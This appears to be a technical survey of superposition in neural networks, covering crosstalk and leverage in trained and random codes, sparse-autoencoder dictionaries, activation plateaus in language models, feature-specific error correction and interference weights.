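Exact error bounds for the 50-neuron ReLU network are easy to compute when few features are active. The network has no biases, so doubling an input doubles the output. Running it 200 times, once for each feature and sign, therefore gives its exact error on every input with one active feature. Two active features give 19,800 combinations of features and signs. Within each combination, the error is linear between the points where some neuron turns on or off, so checking those points and the extreme values is enough. This approach soon becomes impractical as more features become active, because there are more than ten trillion ways to choose ten of them.

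Knowing the codewords makes it easier to estimate interference on ordinary inputs. In a regular code with five neurons per feature, where no two features share more than one neuron, each feature shares a neuron with exactly 45 others. If every feature is active with probability 0.02, then about 40% of the time an active feature shares no neurons with other active features. An inactive feature's whole codeword can switch on only if at least five of those 45 features are active with positive values, which happens on fewer than one input in 10,000.

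As with random directions, someone choosing the input can deliberately pick five such features, although the pseudoinverse readout subtracts some of the resulting crosstalk. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features, each with value 1, can be active in a code before some feature can't be detected reliably with any linear readout and threshold. They read the code before the ReLU and found that 50-neuron codes trained on the fourth-power loss could typically handle any four active features, and random codes any three, so training also improves the worst case, but only by one feature.

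All of these results depend on the training loss. With squared error, training finds a network that is easier to bound but less useful, because about half its outputs are nearly exact for any number of active features and the other half are nearly always wrong when they matter. Borobia and colleagues found the same split between the two losses in networks with up to 400 neurons. Language models train on neither loss, so we can't tell from these experiments whether they would share neurons in this way.

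## Trained feature dictionaries compared with random ones

In the 50-neuron network, training produced a code with slightly less crosstalk than a random one. Researchers can't list a language model's codewords as they can this network's, but they can measure the overlaps between directions in its released weights, or in the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn from its activations. Every released dictionary they have compared with random directions has slightly more crosstalk on average than those directions.

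### Overlap and width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured overlaps in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and used its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. A model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its final activations with that token's row. When they rescaled all rows to length 1, the mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the width of the model. The measurements were too noisy for them to fit a line.

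Overlaps of this kind should affect how well a model predicts text. If the final activations point exactly along the row of the correct token, any overlap between that row and another token's row raises or lowers the other token's score, which changes the probabilities. When the overlaps are small, we can expand the loss in powers of them. The terms proportional to the overlaps cancel except for a small remainder due to correlations in language. The first terms that depend on the width are proportional to the squared overlaps, so this part of the loss should fall as 1/m.

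Liu and colleagues fitted the models' losses on four text collections with the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + \text{constant},$$

using a separate constant for each combination of model family and collection. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. It describes the loss, not the overlaps. They also trained toy networks on 10,240 features with three very different frequency distributions. When the networks represented every feature, the exponents were between 0.89 and 1.01. When strong weight decay made them drop the rarer features, the loss instead depended on how common the dropped features were.

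This agreement doesn't show that wider language models are better because their overlaps are smaller. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues note that the layers' processing of the text also contributes to the loss. To explain an exponent near 1, they must assume that this contribution shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues think the mechanism has yet to be established.

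Even if the explanation is right, a 1/m law doesn't show whether training has spread the directions out well. Random directions in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and for 50,000 tokens in 2,000 dimensions the Welch floor, which is the lower bound on that mean, is only 4% lower. Directions with 20% more overlap than random ones at every width would also follow a 1/m law, with a larger constant.

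The spread of overlap sizes is a better test. Among random directions, the standard deviation of the sizes is about three quarters of their mean, and in an equiangular tight frame it is zero. Liu and colleagues made this comparison only in their toy networks. Among the features with the longest vectors, the sizes usually varied much less than in a random code, especially when all features were about equally common. When a few features were much more common than the rest, the sizes sometimes varied more than in a random code, probably because training gave the common features more room. These toy features were independent, so the result may not hold for text.

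### Leverage

Borobia and colleagues calculate the least crosstalk that any linear readout can have for each feature of a given code, because readout vectors can avoid some of the overlaps between directions. Crosstalk is the sum of squared overlaps between the readout vector and the other features' directions. If the features are independent and have variance 1, this sum equals the variance of the error.

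A readout vector v for feature i must have gain 1, so v · w_i = 1. Its squared overlaps with all the directions, including w_i, add up to

$$\sum_j (v \cdot w_j)^2 = v^\top F v, \qquad F = \sum_j w_j w_j^\top,$$

where F is the frame operator. If the directions span the whole space, F has an inverse, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$1 = (v \cdot w_i)^2 \le (v^\top F v)\,(w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i).$$

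The last factor is the feature's leverage, $h_i = w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i$. The sum of squared overlaps is therefore at least 1/h_i, and the readout vector $F^{-1}w_i/h_i$ reaches this value. The feature's own gain accounts for 1 of it, so the least crosstalk is

$$\frac{1}{h_i} - 1.$$

Leverage lies between 0 and 1. A feature with leverage 1 has no crosstalk under its best readout. A feature has low leverage if the other directions can together reproduce its direction with small coefficients.

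The leverages of all n features add up to m, so their average is m/n however training arranges the code. Because 1/h rises steeply as h falls, taking leverage from one feature and giving it to another that already has as much or more increases the total crosstalk. The total is smallest when every feature has leverage m/n, and the average crosstalk is then exactly at the Welch floor. For any other code, the total exceeds that minimum by

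$$\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i} - \frac{n^2}{m} = \sum_i \frac{(h_i - c)^2}{c^2 h_i}, \qquad c = \frac{m}{n}.$$

The excess over the floor thus measures how unevenly the features share the available dimensions, and features with low leverage count the most.

For example, suppose two features form an antipodal pair on one axis of a plane and a third lies along the other axis. The frame operator has diagonal entries 2 and 1, so the leverages are ½, ½ and 1. The least possible crosstalk is 1 for each feature in the pair and 0 for the third, for a total of 2. Three directions 120 degrees apart each have leverage ⅔ and crosstalk ½, for a total of 1.5, which is the minimum for three features in two dimensions. The uneven arrangement therefore has 4/3 times the minimum crosstalk.

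A code whose features all have equal leverage isn't necessarily useful. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a code that repeats the same set of perpendicular directions. With 64 copies, every feature has leverage 1/64 and the code is exactly at the floor, but no decoder can distinguish a feature from the 63 others that share its direction. Leverage also ignores signs, because reversing a direction leaves F unchanged. Two copies of a set of perpendicular directions therefore have the same leverages as a set of antipodal pairs, although a ReLU can read sparse features from the pairs almost perfectly.

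A mean squared overlap near the floor also only weakly limits the number of large overlaps. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that the fraction of pairs with an overlap of at least τ can't exceed the mean squared overlap divided by τ². For 36,864 directions in 576 dimensions, a mean squared overlap of 1/m still allows each direction to overlap by ½ or more with an average of 256 others. A random code of that size would have almost no overlaps that large. Averages of higher powers are more sensitive to large overlaps, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) lists the corresponding floors.

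### Released dictionaries

Random codes come so close to the floor because their leverage is nearly even. Borobia and colleagues measured seven random codes, and the standard deviation of the leverage was between 0.5% and 2% of its mean. They then rescaled every direction in 40 released matrices to length 1 and made the same calculation. All 40 had more crosstalk than a random code of the same shape, at 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the floor.

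Their paper describes these 40 matrices inconsistently. The main text calls them all sparse autoencoders, but the abstract lists 24 sparse-autoencoder decoders and 16 matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M, which matches the table of results. Each LFM2.5 matrix contains the directions in which one layer's 4,608 neurons write to the model's 1,024-dimensional activations. The lowest and highest of the 40 ratios both belong to autoencoders, so the range is the same for the 24 decoders alone.

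| Code | Number measured | Average crosstalk relative to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 7 | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Autoencoders for SmolLM2-135M with random weights | 10 | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| Autoencoders for the trained SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0105–1.1351 |
| Autoencoders for Pythia-160M | 3 | 1.0674–1.0749 |
| Autoencoders for three Qwen models | 11 | 1.0055–1.2018 |

The research group EleutherAI used the same recipe to train autoencoders on SmolLM2 and on a randomly initialized copy of it. The autoencoders for the copy are not among the 40. In all ten layers, the autoencoder for the trained model had more crosstalk. Fitting an autoencoder produces some excess crosstalk by itself, equal to 43% of the trained model's excess in layer 3 but only 5% in layer 18. Most of the excess therefore depends on what SmolLM2 learned, though this is the only such pair of models tested. The comparison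 doesn't identify which learned property is responsible, but correlated features are one possibility.

Half of the 24 autoencoders are less than 6% above the floor, so the typical size of their crosstalk is within about 3% of the minimum. Even at 1.2018 times the floor, the typical size is about 10% above the minimum. Assuming random directions would therefore give nearly the right average error for any of these dictionaries, provided the features are independent with equal variance and each has its best linear readout.

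Individual features can be much worse off than the average feature. Across the 40 matrices, the standard deviation of the leverage was between 9% and 47% of its mean. The features with the least leverage caused much of the excess.

The ratio depends more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.1849 at layer 9 and 1.0055 at layer 27. For one layer of Pythia-160M, increasing the dictionary from about 5 to 85 entries per dimension raised the ratio only from 1.067 to 1.073, although the relative spread in leverage rose from 28% to 47%. Most of the added spread was presumably among features with high leverage, which have little effect on the sum of 1/h.

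### What a dictionary shows about the model

Very different dictionaries can describe the same activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose dictionary directions were frozen at their random starting values. When the reconstructions replaced a language model's activations, the frozen dictionaries damaged its predictions only modestly more than the ordinary ones did. Dictionaries that training could change only slightly did about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. A random dictionary lies almost exactly at the floor, so a trained dictionary's ratio isn't necessarily a property of the model's own code.

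*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that autoencoders also slightly mix the directions of correlated features unless the training penalty is very weak. For example, if two categories never occur together and the model gives them perpendicular directions, their dictionary entries will be not quite perpendicular.

Unused entries are another problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* explains that an entry can have the right direction and still almost never be active, because the encoder determines when it activates. These entries still affect the leverage of every other feature. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that two autoencoders that compute the same function could therefore have different ratios. Their calculation can't identify the unused entries because it uses only the weights, and finding them requires running the model on text.

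The 16 matrices from LFM2.5 avoid these problems because they are part of the model itself. They are also all above the floor, the lowest at 1.0083. But this shows only that the neurons' output directions have uneven leverage, and a neuron doesn't necessarily correspond to a feature.

### Networks trained on a known task

In small networks with a known task, researchers can read the feature directions from the weights. Borobia and colleagues studied 400 such networks, including untrained controls, mostly on the task of computing twice as many ReLUs as the network has neurons. Their main comparison gave these ratios to the floor.

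| Neurons | Untrained random code | Trained on fourth-power error | Trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0187 | 1.0006 | 18.6 |
| 100 | 1.0099 | 1.0003 | 25.0 |
| 200 | 1.0049 | 1.0002 | 29.9 |
| 400 | 1.0025 | 1.0001 | 32.3 |

Training on the fourth power of the error makes leverage more even than in a random code, the opposite of the result for released dictionaries. Training therefore does not always produce more crosstalk than a random code has.

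The large ratios for squared error have a different cause. These networks mostly ignore about half the features and give them very short directions, which the calculation didn't rescale to length 1. In one group of 50-neuron networks, leverage ranged from 0.0092 to 0.9942. The feature with the least leverage would have a crosstalk of about 108, compared with 1 for a feature of average leverage, because a readout would have to amplify it so much. The networks don't amplify it this way, so a ratio of 18.6 can't be compared directly with the 1.2 of a dictionary whose directions all have the same length.

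Borobia and colleagues also tested whether a network should minimize its crosstalk, by fixing a random code and training only the readout. In networks with 100 and 200 neurons, the trained readout had about 1.9 times the minimum possible crosstalk for its code, but its task loss was about a fifth of the minimum-crosstalk readout's. The ReLU changes the errors before they reach the readout, so the best linear readout of the original code isn't the best one for the task. When the researchers trained the code as well, the readout was accurate and its crosstalk was within 3% of the minimum.

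The excess in a language model's dictionary could similarly be harmless or even useful, since average squared crosstalk counts constructive interference as error.

### Recovery thresholds

Leverage also limits how many features can be active before a linear readout with a threshold must fail on some input. Suppose features have values 0 or 1, and feature i has low leverage. The other directions can then reproduce w_i with small coefficients z_j, some positive and some negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

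$$w_i + \sum_{z_j<0} |z_j|\, w_j = \sum_{z_j>0} z_j\, w_j.$$

If the coefficients are small enough, the left side is an average of activations with feature i present, and the right side is an average of activations with it absent. Because the two averages are equal, no linear readout can put every activation in the first group above a threshold and every activation in the second group below it.

The squares of the smallest possible coefficients add up to $h_i/(1-h_i)$, which limits how many active features the averages require. For a leverage of at most ½, Borobia and colleagues prove that failure is unavoidable once the allowed number of active features k satisfies

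$$k \ge 1 + \sqrt{\frac{(n-1)\,h_i}{1-h_i}}.$$

For the feature with the least leverage in each of the 40 matrices, this happens at 13 to 45 active features, which is 4 to 40 fewer than in a random code of the same shape. Borobia and colleagues describe the random code as "still safe" at the point where the dictionary fails, but the formula cannot prove that a code is safe. In their 50-neuron networks trained on the fourth-power error, it guarantees failure at 11 active features, while an exact calculation shows that failure occurs at five. The difference of 4 to 40 is therefore between upper limits on where failure begins, and the actual difference could be larger or smaller.

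The exact calculation solves an optimization problem for every feature, so it is practical only for small networks. It gives each feature a critical value, and the feature stays readable as long as fewer features than that are active. The lowest critical value in a network rose on average from 4.5 with 50 neurons to 10.5 with 400 after training on the fourth-power error, and from 3.2 to 8.9 for random codes. The gap between trained and random codes peaked at 1.8 with 200 neurons and fell to 1.6 with 400. All the networks were trained for the same number of steps, so the largest ones may have needed more.

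These are worst-case limits, and ordinary use can far exceed them. For a random code with the shape of the SmolLM2 dictionaries, the formula guarantees failure on some input by the time 26 features are active, but those autoencoders run with 64 active entries at a time.

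## Perturbing language models: do they correct errors feature by feature?

Overlaps between feature directions show how much crosstalk a language model's feature readings could contain, but not what later layers do with it. Researchers can test this by changing the activations at one layer, running the remaining layers and measuring how much the result changes. Small changes usually have little effect, but it is harder to show that this is because the model removes crosstalk from individual features.

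### Activation plateaus

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The model's next-word probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves an activation by about two thirds of its length. This flat region is called an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau, so the model is not equally tolerant everywhere.

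Training produces the plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved step by step from one prompt's activation to another's in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The output changed steadily in untrained models, but in trained models it stayed near the first prompt's output and then jumped to the second's. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. Prompts with nearly the same meaning, such as two that differed only in their ending, "mist" or "dust", showed no jump in the smallest model, so they probably share a plateau.

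Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the boundary between them. The plateaus hardly changed when they held the output of the attention blocks constant, but disappeared when they held the output of the MLPs (the blocks of neurons that process each position separately) constant.

Heimersheim and Mendel were looking for something like the correction layers in Hänni and colleagues' hand-built networks, which erase small errors before they accumulate. Plateaus are consistent with this kind of error correction but are weak evidence for it. One reader of their report replied that a model could show the same results without any superposition, as long as it represents features linearly and behaves correctly on ordinary text. Heimersheim answered that some kind of error correction still seems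 necessary, though it may not be this kind.

### Features against their mixtures

A plateau alone is not enough to correct crosstalk. Crosstalk reaches a layer as many small contributions from different features, whereas a real signal is one large contribution along a single feature direction. To remove crosstalk and keep the signal, a network must respond more to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

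Later work weakened the evidence from Heimersheim and Mendel's early test of this. They found that an activation left the plateau sooner when moved toward another real activation than when moved toward an artificial one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) pointed out that moving from one activation toward another also subtracts the original, which has a large effect of its own. When Lee and Heimersheim instead moved an activation along the difference between two unrelated activations, real and artificial differences had almost the same effect.

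Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compare pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. They rotate an activation at layer 2 toward a chosen direction and measure how far the activations move at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance crosses a threshold. For each pair, they set the threshold at half the largest distance that the less responsive direction can produce. They then make the two directions perpendicular and repeat the measurement for a range of mixtures.

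Their model says that the response to a change depends only on

$$a_1 |v_1|^p + a_2 |v_2|^p,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the components of the change along the two directions, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their sensitivities. Suppose we measure each component in units of the change that breaks the plateau along that direction alone. The plateau then breaks when $|v_1|^p + |v_2|^p = 1$. A 50–50 mixture of size r has a component of r/√2 along each direction, so it breaks the plateau when

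$$2\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt 2}\right)^p = 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = 2^{\frac12 - \frac1p}.$$

If p = 2, then r = 1, and the mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the squared components add up to the squared length of the change whichever perpendicular axes we use. We therefore can't use the response to distinguish the two original directions from any other perpendicular pair in their plane. If p = 3, the mixture has to be 12% larger than either direction alone to break the plateau. As p grows without limit, only the larger component matters, and the required increase approaches 41%.

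When p = 2, features don't reliably stand out from mixtures, even if the model is more sensitive to some features than to others. A mixture of a sensitive feature and an insensitive one has a stronger effect than the insensitive one alone. The problem is worse when there are more features than dimensions (n > m), because a response with p = 2 has at most m independent axes and cannot single out n directions. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

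Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted p to several kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations for matched prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages, and kept the 318 pairs of directions with little overlap. MELBO searches for directions with a large downstream effect, without using labeled examples. The last column of the table below converts the median exponent into the extra size that a 50–50 mixture needs.

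| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder entries | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Averaged differences of unrelated activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

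The averaged differences are the most demanding control. They come from the same kind of calculation as the contrastive directions, but the prompts in each pair are unrelated. Using directions in which activations tend to vary is therefore not enough to produce an exponent above 2. The exponent also fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0 as the researchers rotated contrastive directions toward random ones.

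They repeated the contrastive test in five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and with different layers, thresholds and measures of the response. The median stayed between 2.11 and 2.50. The evidence for the other candidate features is weaker. The interval for MELBO nearly reaches 2, and the sparse-autoencoder result comes from the 33 most active entries of a single dictionary.

The difference between features and mixtures is consistent but small. If the same formula held for many perpendicular, equally sensitive directions, a change spread evenly over K of them would have to be K^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one to have the same effect. For 1,000 directions and p = 2.3, this factor is only 1.6, so a network with this exponent would suppress crosstalk rather weakly.

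Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. They tested this on a small network by Dmitry Vaintrob that removes noise from a list of feature values, using 1,024 neurons for up to 16,384 features. Along the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones, it was between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values for the contrastive directions.

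This shows that the method can detect error correction where it exists and that imprecise directions lower the exponent, but not how imprecise the contrastive directions are. The small network also differs from a language model in that each feature has its own input coordinate, so features overlap only in the neurons, whereas a language model's features presumably overlap in the activations that the researchers perturb.

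A single pair with p above 2 is not conclusive either, because even in a linear network, a mixture needs to be larger if the downstream effects of its two directions partly cancel. A cosine of −0.09 between those effects would give a fitted exponent of 2.3. Reversing one direction would make the effects reinforce each other and lower the exponent below 2, so this explanation requires the effects to oppose each other in most of the 318 pairs. That seems unlikely, but testing each pair with one direction reversed would show whether they do.

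### Basins and curved surfaces

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may be unrelated to crosstalk. Training might instead make models robust around typical activations, and each plateau would then be a basin where later layers pull nearby points back toward those activations. The difference between features and mixtures would remain, but its purpose would be less clear.

Another possibility is that natural activations lie on or near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. A model could correct errors by moving activations back toward that surface, without treating the same feature directions as special everywhere. The right correction would then depend on where the activation started.

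*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for basins. The researchers measured how fast the output moved as the input went around a circle through two activations. When both activations were natural, the output moved slowly near each one and quickly in between, so the two lay in separate basins. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones generally had no such barrier. The height of the barrier alone distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an accuracy score of 0.94 to above 0.99 in three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

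Some of these basins correspond to recognizable features. Activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three different basins in a plane spanned by language directions. Finlayson and colleagues took a version of Llama and moved the activation at the start of a reply from a "compliance" basin into a "refusal" basin. The model then refused to explain why the sky is blue.

They also used the basins to make a model switch from English to Chinese. They changed each activation by the amount that would move it to the flattest point of the next basin. On text from a source they had not used for tuning, the most likely next token was in a non-Chinese script 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% when they changed every activation by the best fixed amount. This modest improvement shows that the basins help predict an intervention's effect.

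We would expect separate basins along a language direction if the model corrected each feature toward "on" or "off", but also if it pulled activations toward familiar combinations of features. Testing new combinations can help distinguish these explanations, because a network that corrects features one at a time should tolerate errors around any reasonable combination.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built such combinations from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They replaced each active entry with another that was active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. The resulting activations had weaker plateaus than real ones. Choosing entries whose overlaps resembled those in real activations reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Error in the autoencoder's reconstructions explained little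 of the difference.

This evidence favors correction that depends on the combination of features as well as on individual features. It is not decisive, because dictionary entries may not be the model's own features, and choosing entries at random can produce combinations that no text would produce. Both kinds of correction could also operate together.

When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize the exponent p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. These preliminary experiments suggest that, even if models do correct errors feature by feature, an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

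### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

A related line of work began with an unintended perturbation, the error that a sparse autoencoder always makes when it reconstructs an activation. If this error is unstructured noise, replacing the activation with its reconstruction should do about as much harm as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction.

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee made this comparison in GPT-2 small and found that the reconstructions changed the next-word probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as random errors of equal size. He measured the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one position in the text, so it did not depend on errors accumulating across positions. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological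 and did not know their cause.

Part of the explanation is that random directions are unusually harmless. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions has only a small component along any direction the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim therefore compared the reconstructions with more realistic errors, using differences between two unrelated real activations or between two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones. These errors changed the predictions about as much as the reconstructions did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

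Reconstruction errors are thus no longer pathological compared with ordinary variation between activations. They still do more harm than noise of the same size that is equally strong in every direction, as Gurnee measured.

Lee and Heimersheim also found errors that do less harm than their size suggests. Some autoencoders learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their reconstructions are further from the original activations, but moving along their error directions had little effect up to a distance of about 50, after which the effect rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer were about 82 apart on average. Training had evidently put the errors in directions that have little effect on the model at shorter distances.

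Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the error can be predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were independent noise. They fitted a linear map from activations to errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested it on separate text. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors, typically about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most layers.

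Missing features would produce this pattern. If the dictionary has no entry for feature j, the error contains $f_j w_j$ whenever the feature is active. A linear readout can recover much of $f_j$ from the original activation, so it can also predict this part of the error. Larger dictionaries should have fewer missing features, and the predictable part did shrink as the dictionaries grew.

The unpredictable part of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers for a given number of active entries. Engels and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from the autoencoder assigning slightly wrong values to features it has learned. They say some could also come from a dense component of the activations that no sparse dictionary could represent. To check their method, they added known amounts of noise to artificial activations built from dictionary entries, and their estimates of the different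 kinds of error closely matched the amounts added. The same check failed for activations built from random directions, which is further evidence that random codes are a poor substitute for real ones in such tests.

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Losing the part that looks most like noise therefore harms predictions about as much, for its size, as losing the rest.

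### What a random-noise model leaves out

Explaining a network with a dictionary requires an assumption about the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out. The simplest is that this part acts like noise of the same size, equally strong in every direction. Gurnee's comparison shows that, for GPT-2 small, this assumption underestimates the change in predictions by a factor of two or more. Noise with the covariance of real activations does much better on average, at least in some layers, and its covariance is easy to estimate.

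Matching the covariance still treats the error as independent of the activation, but Engels and colleagues could predict part of the error from the activation. This matters when errors combine. Suppose a later layer averages a reading over 100 positions in a text about a feature that the dictionary lacks. Independent errors would shrink tenfold in the average, but the missing feature shifts the reading in the same direction at every position, so its error would not shrink. A better model would keep the predictable part of the error as an explicit function of the activation and treat only the remainder as noise.

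Plateaus add a further difficulty because the effect of an error is not proportional to its size. Two errors that are each too small to move an activation off a plateau may do so together. An estimate based on small amounts of noise can therefore underestimate the effect of larger amounts. The exponent results also suggest that errors concentrated on a single feature reach the plateau's edge slightly sooner than errors spread over many.

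A plateau also does not give a radius within which every change is safe. The published angles are mostly medians over prompts, for a limited set of directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that, by one measure, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. A worst-case bound would have to cover the most responsive direction at every activation, including directions that nobody has tested.

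## Large weights between features that never interact

Changing a model's activations shows how strongly its output responds to crosstalk, but not which connections carry the crosstalk from one feature to another. Someone who wants to read a network like a computer program needs a list of those connections. With superposition, most connections on the list are between unrelated features.

### Virtual weights

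Researchers call the strength of the link from an earlier feature j to a later feature i a virtual weight. It is

$$U_{ij} = r_i \cdot (M w_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the direction that feature j adds to the activations, M is the product of any matrices on the path between the two, and $r_i$ is the direction along which the network reads feature i. When feature j has value $f_j$, it adds $U_{ij} f_j$ to the input of feature i. The network never stores $U_{ij}$ as a separate number, which is why it is called virtual.

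If $r_i$ and $Mw_j$ are unit vectors in unrelated random directions, the virtual weight typically has a magnitude of about 1/√m, so almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight. This happens at the output of any ordinary language model. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from activations with 4,096 dimensions. Random directions there would give weights with a typical magnitude of about 0.016.

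Unwanted weights are larger when the later feature combines several earlier ones. Suppose $r_i$ is the sum of the directions of c features that should affect feature i. The weight from an unrelated feature is the sum of its overlaps with all c directions, which is typically √(c/m) in m dimensions. With 20 intended inputs and 256 dimensions, this weight is typically 0.28, compared with 1 for an intended input.

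A large weight has no effect on data where its source is never active. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) accounts for this in a measure for pairs of dictionary entries. The measure multiplies their overlap by how often they are active together and by the average product of their values when they are. Two entries that point in almost the same direction but are never active together score zero.

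### A toy model with a known circuit

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied these unwanted links, which they call interference weights, in networks whose intended circuit they knew. They describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

Their first network is the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Its task is to copy each feature to the output, so the intended circuit has 100 weights of 1 and 9,900 weights of 0. The network can't implement this exactly, because its matrix of virtual weights has rank at most 20. If the 100 intended weights stayed at 1, the others would have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20, by the Welch floor.

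The researchers trained two copies from different random starts and compared their weights. The intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still did not match between the copies. It is therefore reasonable to treat them as a fresh random draw for each network here, where features are independent. This may be less reasonable for text, since Gong and colleagues found many overlaps that two separately trained language models shared.

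Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between a weight and its ideal value, roughly what training would produce if features didn't have to share dimensions. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. Suppose superposition has shrunk a weight from an ideal 1 to 0.7. The first definition gives an interference of −0.3, while the second counts the whole 0.7 as part of the circuit.

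The observed weights may not be a linear compression of the ideal weights, which would make the ideal weights harder to recover. For example, if two features share an axis in opposite directions and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough. That weight isn't the sum of a separate weight for each feature.

A second network, with a less tidy circuit, has 128 features in 16 dimensions, split into eight groups of 16. Each possible connection within a group exists with probability 0.1 and has a strength between 0 and 1, which gives about 205 intended connections among 16,384 virtual weights. With random directions, interference weights would typically be about 0.18, larger than nearly a fifth of the intended connections. Interference weights and intended connections overlapped similarly in the trained network, so no size threshold separates them. Olah and colleagues chose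 these settings to reproduce a pattern from an earlier one-layer language model, so the match shows only that superposition could explain the pattern.

A weight's effect on the loss was a better indicator than its size of whether it belonged to the intended circuit. However, measuring that effect for every pair of features takes far too much computation in a large model, and the method tests only one weight at a time.

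*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reproduced the second network, with its input matrix frozen, and tested removing weights jointly. Its method learns a ranking of the weights by testing many sets of them. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the intact network, so some of the interference was harmful. A different method, which averages gradients over partial removals, was better at recovering the known connections. The best weights to keep for a low loss therefore differ slightly from the intended ones.

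### Interference weights in a language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer with one layer, 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse model that imitates the MLP using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, and added the transcoder's error back as a correction. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those that pass through attention. There are 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

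They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight changes the model's predictions, in nats, the unit of its loss. For a weight that adds c to the score of a token with predicted probability p, it is the average of

$$\tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,c^2.$$

A large weight can therefore have little effect if its source is rarely active or if other paths make its target implausible. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, the loss changes by

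$$\log\!\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-c})\right),$$

plus c if the token is the correct one.

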